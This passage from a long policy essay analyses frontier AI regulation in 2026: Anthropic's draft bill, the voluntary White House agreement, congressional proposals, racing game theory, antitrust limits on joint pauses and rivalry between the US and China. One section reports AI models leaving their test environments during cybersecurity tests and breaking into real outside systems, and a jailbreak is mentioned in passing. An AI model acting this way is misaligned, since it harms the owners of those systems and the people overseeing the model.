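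A danger 6 to 12 months away is probably not "imminent" in the sense either bill requires. Officials who fully accepted Amodei's forecast might therefore have had no grounds to act on it under his company's draft or the FRONTIER Act's emergency power.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessments by developers
- compulsory testing and auditing
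- outside evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI
- a power to delay or stop progress when safety requires it

His December post added that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. This position on preemption is much stronger than the October draft's, and stronger than the FRONTIER Act's. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a short piece in the conservative magazine National Review, says that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

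### Why the draft was weaker than the essay

Critics mostly blame self-interest. The provisions on evaluators fit this explanation best, since letting a developer choose its own auditor helps the developer with no obvious benefit to the public. A single federal rule would also spare Anthropic from dealing with many state laws. But Amodei says the company has pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and it supported the audit requirement in Illinois. A company that only wanted light rules would have had little reason to do so.

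Anthropic also had good reason to fear arbitrary use of government power. It was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the Trump administration imposed export controls on its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two days after the June essay appeared. Masnick (2026) reports that the company shut off access to both. The administration acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, which Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported to the government. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as further evidence that companies and officials need a more stable system of regulation.

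This fear could explain why the draft relied on courts and limited the Commerce Department so tightly. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. But Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, it would have restricted a new safety power without preventing a repeat of June, when the use of an existing power hurt the company.

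The draft could also have been a compromise meant to pass. Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to support any AI law that didn't limit regulation by the states or the federal government. That helps explain the preemption, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had also included, but it explains the weak evaluators and the court procedure less well, because three Republicans had already sponsored a bill with stronger versions of both. Amodei's statement that nobody was seriously trying to pass the draft also makes this explanation harder to believe.

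Each explanation therefore accounts for a different part of the text, and haste may also account for some of it. Anthropic's response to the next serious bill will be more informative. If the company supports a regulator that can suspend a model before having to defend the decision, it will be accepting a real risk to its own business.

### Lobbying and election money

Most of what companies ask for is not public. Amodei says that for each opinion article he publishes, many private efforts take up as much of his time. He also says that one investor tried to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 outright by making an extreme threat, which Amodei compared to the Mafia's methods. Without the leak in October, outsiders could have judged Anthropic's federal policy only by its essays.

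Developers and their backers also spend money on opposite sides of elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, support Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. Amodei says Anthropic has paid for efforts to counter the fund. Brockman's support does not make the fund's policy OpenAI's policy, but a legislator who supports a strict bill may face a well-funded campaign backed by the president of a company whose chief executive has warned of extinction.

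Anthropic's spending is a more costly signal than an essay, but it is ambiguous. The company could be paying to protect the public, to make its competitors take the precautions it already takes, or both.

### Critics who reject the premise

Some critics think the stronger proposals are worse than the weak draft. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Another critic blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that the public does not trust the industry, and that it would be fairer to criticize AI companies for not yet delivering the benefits they promised.

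His December post attracted almost 1.9 million views and much anger, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). One user asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and accused him of trying to control who may build AI. Others thought he wanted to suppress open models, whose weights anyone can download, because they threaten Anthropic's business.

These are versions of the theory that industries seek regulation to burden their competitors. Amodei says he read the economic literature on regulatory capture in 2024 and concluded that capture happens in some industries, but that critics' application of the idea to AI makes almost no sense. The size thresholds partly support him. Under the June framework, a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget would have no duties, and most of the cost would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.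 But complying might cost those rivals more, because Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators and its rivals would have to start.

The concern about open models is harder to answer with a size threshold. If a regulator suspends a model that runs on a company's own computers, the company can switch it off. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied its weights, so a regulator would have to be much surer of its safety before release. The same rule could therefore delay open models for longer than closed ones. The extra caution may be justified, since users can also strip out an open model's safeguards, but it would still help companies that sell access to closed models.

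The FRONTIER Act could also affect small companies through the models they build on. It counts later modifications towards its 10²⁶ threshold, so a start-up that substantially retrained a very large open model might be classed as a frontier developer. The heaviest duties would not apply to it, because they depend on spending. Congress could remove the doubt about its classification by stating who counts as the developer of a modified model.

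## Why did the companies' safety agreement of September 2026 stay voluntary?

On 29 September 2026, about two weeks before Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, six companies agreed with President Trump to control and audit their frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI train these models, and Nvidia sells many of the chips used to train them. Their agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is voluntary, although members of Congress were discussing several binding proposals that month.

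### Early access without a power to block

Concern about AI hacking grew in the spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability, according to the institute's December report on newer models.

In early June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It lets developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models for a 30-day review, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Developers can decline, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. Thirty days might be enough to warn the owners of vulnerable software. But if officials thought a model was too dangerous to release,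 they would have to persuade the developer or use another legal power, such as the export controls they imposed on Anthropic's newest models that month.

On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. The meeting produced another voluntary framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The government did not publish it, and smaller AI companies complained.

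### Models that left their tests

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

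Other developers had similar problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before that attack.

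These incidents were more like aviation's near misses than its crashes. They did little damage but showed that several leading developers could not reliably contain their models.

### What Congress was considering

The first response in the House was an attempt to speed up the FRONTIER Act. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for a September markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted to add language on containing models.

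On 15 September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a different remedy, a duty of care, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist. AI companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions, and the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof. This would put more of the burden on developers than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would. It would also raise the question of what counts as "reasonable", which had troubled critics of New York's original RAISE Act.

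The next day 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories of the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. They argued that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts showed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They made three main requests:

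- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent audits should be compulsory.
- Federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed.

The signatories acknowledged that voluntary agreements had made companies more open, but objected that the companies still decide how open to be. Their letter was clearer about who should set the standards than about what the standards should contain. They did not propose a test that a model must pass or name an agency to be in charge.

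Another Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, 15 days longer than the review period in Trump's order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it on 29 September, the day the companies signed their agreement. He could do so alone because the bill's supporters had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a lengthy debate and a recorded vote but allows any senator to stop a bill by objecting.

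Cruz's objection was consistent with his record. In 2025 he introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, and he has argued that heavy regulation would hold back American companies competing with China.

### How the agreement came about

The idea for the agreement came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed AI. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang gathered support, and administration officials helped shape the text.

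The companies promised four "layers" of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. The companies agreed on dates only on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Part | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
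| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor | Let an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

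The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time, but said they would carry them out whether or not a law required it.

### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement sets no penalty and does not say who would enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

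Each company can choose its own controls and its own auditor. The auditor judges whether the controls work as intended, so weak controls could pass. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and the agreement's four parts do not require the company to publish them or send them to the government. They also do not say when a company must hold back a model. In that respect the agreement is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, but it is stronger in requiring an outside auditor and a board committee.

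State law could give some of the promises legal force. A large developer that copied the agreement's four parts into the safety framework it publishes in California would have to follow them or risk a penalty. But a company could avoid that risk by leaving them out.

Most of the agreement also repeated earlier promises. In 2023 leading developers promised President Biden that they would use internal and external testers to check their models for biological, cyber and other dangers. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended those promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later there was still no such federal law, and the companies were making another set of promises to a different president. Microsoft and Amazon had joined the 2023 pledge but did not sign the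 new one, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch.

### Is a voluntary agreement better than nothing?

Supporters can point to the agreement's speed, since its signatories are due to hire auditors about a year before Illinois's compulsory audits begin. It also covers Meta, which had refused to sign the European code of practice. Zuckerberg described the agreement as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but accepts that it leaves other questions unanswered.

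Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the agreement balances regulation with freedom to innovate, including freedom to develop better safety methods (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). There was also some evidence that a developer would restrain itself. The day before the agreement, OpenAI had stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Sam Altman said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

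Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should place "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents, and warned of greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

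The history of industry codes supports the sceptics more than the supporters. The AI agreement includes outside audits, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care code lacked at first. But if a signatory ignores its auditor, no regulator can close the company's data centre as the NRC closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

### From October to December

In early October Trump announced a task force to oversee AI policy, called the Super Intelligence Force after the term he had ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

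The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and one of its aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). In mid-October it adopted its charter and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

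The December deadlines made the promises easier to check but did not make them law. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the dates "binding" but says nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the agreement itself "nonbinding". The first useful evidence will probably come in 2027, since the companies have until the end of December just to hire their auditors.

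The November elections improved the chances of a law but did not make one likely. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs in both chambers and decide which bills get a vote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

More people are now competing to shape that law. Anthropic and OpenAI published new statements on regulation around the start of December. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, then sent Congress a seven-point plan that includes a separate AI regulator. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had asked Clayton's task force for strong security standards for AI agents, although Congress could set such standards itself.

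In early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia made new promises in Britain by signing the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles had invited people to discuss AI two months before. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the ten principles. The companies promised to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep it under human control. LaCasse describes the principles' legal force as unclear. They also cover more than the American agreement, including the environment, fairness and human dignity, and are broader, so it would be harder to show that a company had broken them.

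### Too little harm, or too little time?

One explanation for the lack of a law is that the summer's incidents did not hurt enough people. They did get Congress's attention, and within two months of Anthropic's first disclosure, a representative was seeking a vote, senators were negotiating and 20 organisations were demanding binding standards. A disaster that killed many people would probably have made it harder for Cruz to object or for Trump to rely on the companies' word.

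But laws can pass without a disaster. Illinois made audits compulsory on 6 July, before Anthropic disclosed any of these incidents. Congress also had only two months to act, and even the Federal Aviation Act, which it hurried through after the collisions of 1958, took about three. The lack of a federal AI law by the end of September is therefore weak evidence that the incidents were too small to produce one.

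### Competition with China

Trump gave competition with China as a reason to avoid restrictions. On the day of the agreement, he said there would be no "second place" in AI and promised never to "stifle" the technology. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also saw little reason to cooperate with China on safety, because the United States was ahead.

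Fear of falling behind could explain opposition to a power to delay models, since American companies might lose their lead during a delay. It is a poor explanation for keeping audits voluntary, because an audit takes about as much of a company's time whether a law requires it or the company has promised it. A law would also bind American competitors that had not signed. The administration restricted American models when it imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, so competition did not always outweigh its other concerns.

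### White House opposition

There is stronger evidence that the White House preferred voluntary measures. It chose them in June, August and September, then gave its task force the aim of preventing overregulation. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance openly favoured working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also argued that the models were too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, although the agreement he signed that day requires outside auditors to assess the companies' controls.

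The June export controls show that this preference was not a general dislike of government power. The administration imposed them using a power it already had and could apply to one company at short notice. A safety law would have set conditions on how officials used their power, as well as on what companies did.

However, a president can't stop Congress from passing a bill, and no frontier AI bill reached Trump's desk. His opposition could still discourage Republicans from spending time on a bill he might veto. Speaker Johnson, who had great influence over which bills the House considered, had helped inspire the agreement and attended the White House lunch.

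The companies may also have hoped to reduce pressure for a law. Zuckerberg circulated his draft within two weeks of the news about the Senate's duty-of-care talks, and Meta had opposed both California's SB 1047 and the European code. The timing suggests a connection, but the draft could equally have been a response to the hacking incidents. The signatories' aims also differed, since Amodei kept asking for a binding law after he signed.

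### Procedure and disagreement in Congress

Cruz's objection explains why the Safety Board bill did not pass on 29 September, but much less about the year as a whole. An objection to unanimous consent forces supporters to use the slower ordinary process, in which a determined majority with enough votes can still pass the bill. The House would also have had to pass it. The FRONTIER Act stalled in a House committee, where no senator could block it.

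Disagreement about the remedy is a more likely explanation for inaction in both chambers. The two Senate proposals relied on different powers from those in the FRONTIER Act, and the coalition opposed weakening state laws, which the FRONTIER Act would partly displace. Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that new technology had made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete. He had reason to present inaction as unavoidable, but the competing proposals support his claim about consensus.

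Despite their other disagreements, the six companies, the coalition and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors all supported some form of outside review. Congress could have passed a short law requiring only the four parts of the agreement, which the signatories had suggested might make sense one day. Disagreement about stronger powers and state laws explains why Congress did not pass a comprehensive bill, but White House opposition better explains why even these four parts stayed voluntary.

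The next Congress could help show whether Trump's opposition or disagreement about the remedy was the larger obstacle to binding rules. If Democrats unite behind one bill and Trump vetoes it, his opposition will clearly have been decisive. If they control both chambers and still can't agree on a bill, disagreement about the remedy will look more important.

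## What makes frontier AI harder to regulate than a reactor, an aircraft or a drug?

Competition can lead AI developers to take risks that all of them would rather avoid. Suppose that two developers each choose between care, which means testing a model thoroughly before release, and speed, which means getting it out first. This table gives one developer's payoff, in invented units, for each combination:

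| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 8 | 3 |
| Developer is fast | 10 | 5 |

A developer gets 2 more by choosing speed than by being careful, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both choose speed and get 5 each, although both would have got 8 by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why agreement about the danger may not stop a race

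Suppose that speed is dangerous, and that each fast developer adds an expected loss, L, for both developers. A fast developer with a careful rival gets 10 − L, and two fast developers get 5 − 2L each. Care becomes the better choice only if L is greater than 2. If L is 1.5, both developers still choose speed, even if they agree completely about the danger, and they end up with 2 each instead of the 8 each they would have had if both had been careful.

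L includes only the loss that a developer's own speed would add to its own costs. It excludes harm to the public and the danger that rivals would create anyway. A chief executive could put the chance of a catastrophe at 25% but believe that slowing down would lower it only to 24.9%. Elon Musk reasoned similarly in remarks that Friedman quotes, saying he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

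A penalty can change the choice even if the developers disagree about the risk. With a penalty of 3, a fast developer gets 7 against a careful rival and 2 against a fast one. Care is then better by 1 in both cases, even if L is 0, and if both developers are careful, neither pays anything. But the authority must catch offenders reliably. If it catches only half of them, a fast developer pays 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 gained from speed, so the penalty would have to exceed 4.

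Real developers make this choice repeatedly, so a careful one can threaten to speed up permanently if its rival speeds up. With L at 0, that threat keeps both careful if each developer values every future round at least 40% as much as the one before. However, the threat works only if each can see what the other is doing and expects the race to continue. A company that thinks the first developer to automate AI research will win permanently has little reason to fear retaliation.

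Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must together contribute enough to avert a disaster. When they don't know where the threshold for disaster is, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. AI developers are in a similar position, because nobody can yet measure how close a model is to causing a catastrophe.

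### What developers say about slowing down

Many employees of frontier AI companies describe this kind of trap. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

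Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a pause by one company would change who was in front but achieve little else. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both positions are reasonable for competing developers, but neither requires a company to give anything up until its rivals or a government act.

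Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, doubts that coordination is so hard. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she points out that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all warn of a huge danger, and asks why four such powerful people can't simply agree to avoid it. This is probably the best reply to pessimism about rivalry, because four people can negotiate far more easily than the thousands of companies that emit greenhouse gases. But they would still need a way to check one another's work and a lawful way to punish cheating.

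In September, Amodei tried to supply some of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development faster than people could learn to control it. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
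3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on alignment. He does not want to halt training, though. He saw little point in the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

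Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Embedded evaluators would make cheating easier to detect, which is one condition for cooperation in a repeated game. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. In the repeated game, too, better detection doesn't deter cheating if there is no penalty.

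Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown could help the leader keep its lead, so proposing one is only weak evidence that the leader is making a sacrifice.

Anthropic's later actions are better evidence. In November it promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between the 14-day wait and the one he wants in law suggests how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the same.

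Amodei also thinks competition can reward care. In the second part of his essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If care attracted enough talent and customers for its payoff in the game to exceed 2, developers would choose it without a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also speeds up the race by staying near the front, and that its own standards are still far too low. The recruitment effect is likely to be strongest for precautions that job candidates can see and that take little time.

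### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

Developers who agreed to slow down together might break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering the reasons for them. As Felstead explains, a joint pause takes the form of a promise by competitors not to develop or release products, so a court might treat it as a limit on output.

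*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out the most detailed scheme of this kind. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, antitrust law is a minor obstacle, but the scheme is weak. A formal commitment with inspections and consequences for cheating would work better, but those features would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

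Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an agreement that prevented a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could still advise against risking years of litigation and triple damages.

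The antitrust risk became real on 18 September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their case from public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for permission as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, though they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

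Officials were reluctant to grant AI developers an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration thought the companies wanted protection from competitors, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to explain what cooperation they would allow. One argued that developers' incentives made regulation before release the better policy.

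Antitrust law is a narrower obstacle to joint safety work than the debate may suggest. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several ways to do such work. Sharing a testing method, for example, is much safer legally than agreeing on a release date. Felstead notes that a law requiring every developer to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Developers who sincerely want to slow down together therefore have an extra reason to support binding regulation.

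### Self-regulation with a government behind it

A law could also let the industry write its own binding rules under government supervision. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American securities brokers. More than 3,000 brokerage firms must belong to it, and their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or bar them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can change its rules.

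Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar supervising agency for AI and give legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body. Every large developer would have to join the forum. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological dangers, for example, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. The forum could suspend the model if the developer skipped those tests, and the agency could sue if the forum failed to act.

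This would give the developers the enforceable penalty that is missing from the game, and congressional authorisation would protect them from antitrust claims. It would also give industry inspectors more legal authority than the nuclear industry's INPO has. However, FINRA can expel one broker out of 3,000 without disturbing the market, while an AI body might have only a dozen members. Expelling one could remove a large part of the industry's capacity, so the threat would be less credible. Each company would also have a seat on the board that set its rules.

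Thomas accepts that the small membership concentrates power, and recommends strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. But the public can watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000. Thomas also thinks the scheme could win political support by offering binding rules to safety campaigners and uniform rules to the industry, though the FRONTIER Act offered a similar bargain and stalled.

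### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman's shared liability would give developers a financial interest in their rivals' safety, because they would have to cover any catastrophic damage that the responsible company could not afford. In the simple game, however, this alone does not change anyone's choice, because a developer pays for a rival's recklessness whether or not it is careful itself. If a fast rival adds 4 to a developer's expected liability, the developer gets −1 if it is careful and 1 if it is fast, so speed is still worth 2 more.

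The scheme therefore depends on how the companies act. Friedman expects them to press one another to accept audits, share safety tools and set up mutual insurance that charges careless members more. The contracts for these arrangements could include the penalty the scheme lacks. Because they would be agreements between competitors, Friedman suggests adding an antitrust exemption to the law.

Liability could directly affect a developer's choices if reckless developers had to pay a larger share of the costs. But Friedman's suggested formula would use factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI, which measure a developer's size better than its caution. Thomas objects that the companies would recreate a self-regulatory body through private bargaining, without public participation or accountability.

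Developers may also resist shared liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants responsibility for harm to depend on fault, but shared liability would make careful companies pay for a careless one's mistakes. Supervised self-regulation looks stronger because it penalises speed directly, though shared liability could add pressure on a weak industry body.

### Rivalry between countries

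Governments face a similar game, and no authority above them can impose a penalty. But they share many fears. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control as dangers that worry governments with very different political systems. South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework also use the same threshold as California to identify models of concern, roughly 10²⁶ training operations.

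Joint statements by the United States and China have so far required little of either country. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it does not oblige either country to restrain an AI developer.

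Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this promise. Without a written commitment, neither government can easily show that the other has broken the promise.

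Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each signatory can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a binding version would have left out the two leading AI powers.

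Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). His appeal isn't binding, because a Secretary-General can't make law. To make such a framework binding, governments would have to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

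The best argument that countries could regulate frontier AI is that training it depends on things that are hard to hide or replace. Belfield argued in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies, because only they could afford such training. By 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Inspectors could check for undeclared training without seeing the developer's data, by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that someone was using the chip for undeclared training.

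Belfield would also let countries import advanced chips only if their AI regulation passed an international inspection. Governments enforce aviation standards in a similar way, by restricting foreign airlines' access to their airports. The chip rule could put strong pressure on smaller countries, but a country that made its own advanced chips would have much less to lose. The rule would also weaken if researchers found ways to build dangerous models with less computing power.

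Experts disagree about how much the United States could achieve alone. Amodei argues that it has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and wants export controls to slow China down. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. They disagree largely about how long alignment research will take. A national law could provide most of the protection needed if the research takes a year, but would need a matching agreement with China if it takes ten.

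### Laws that move more slowly than models

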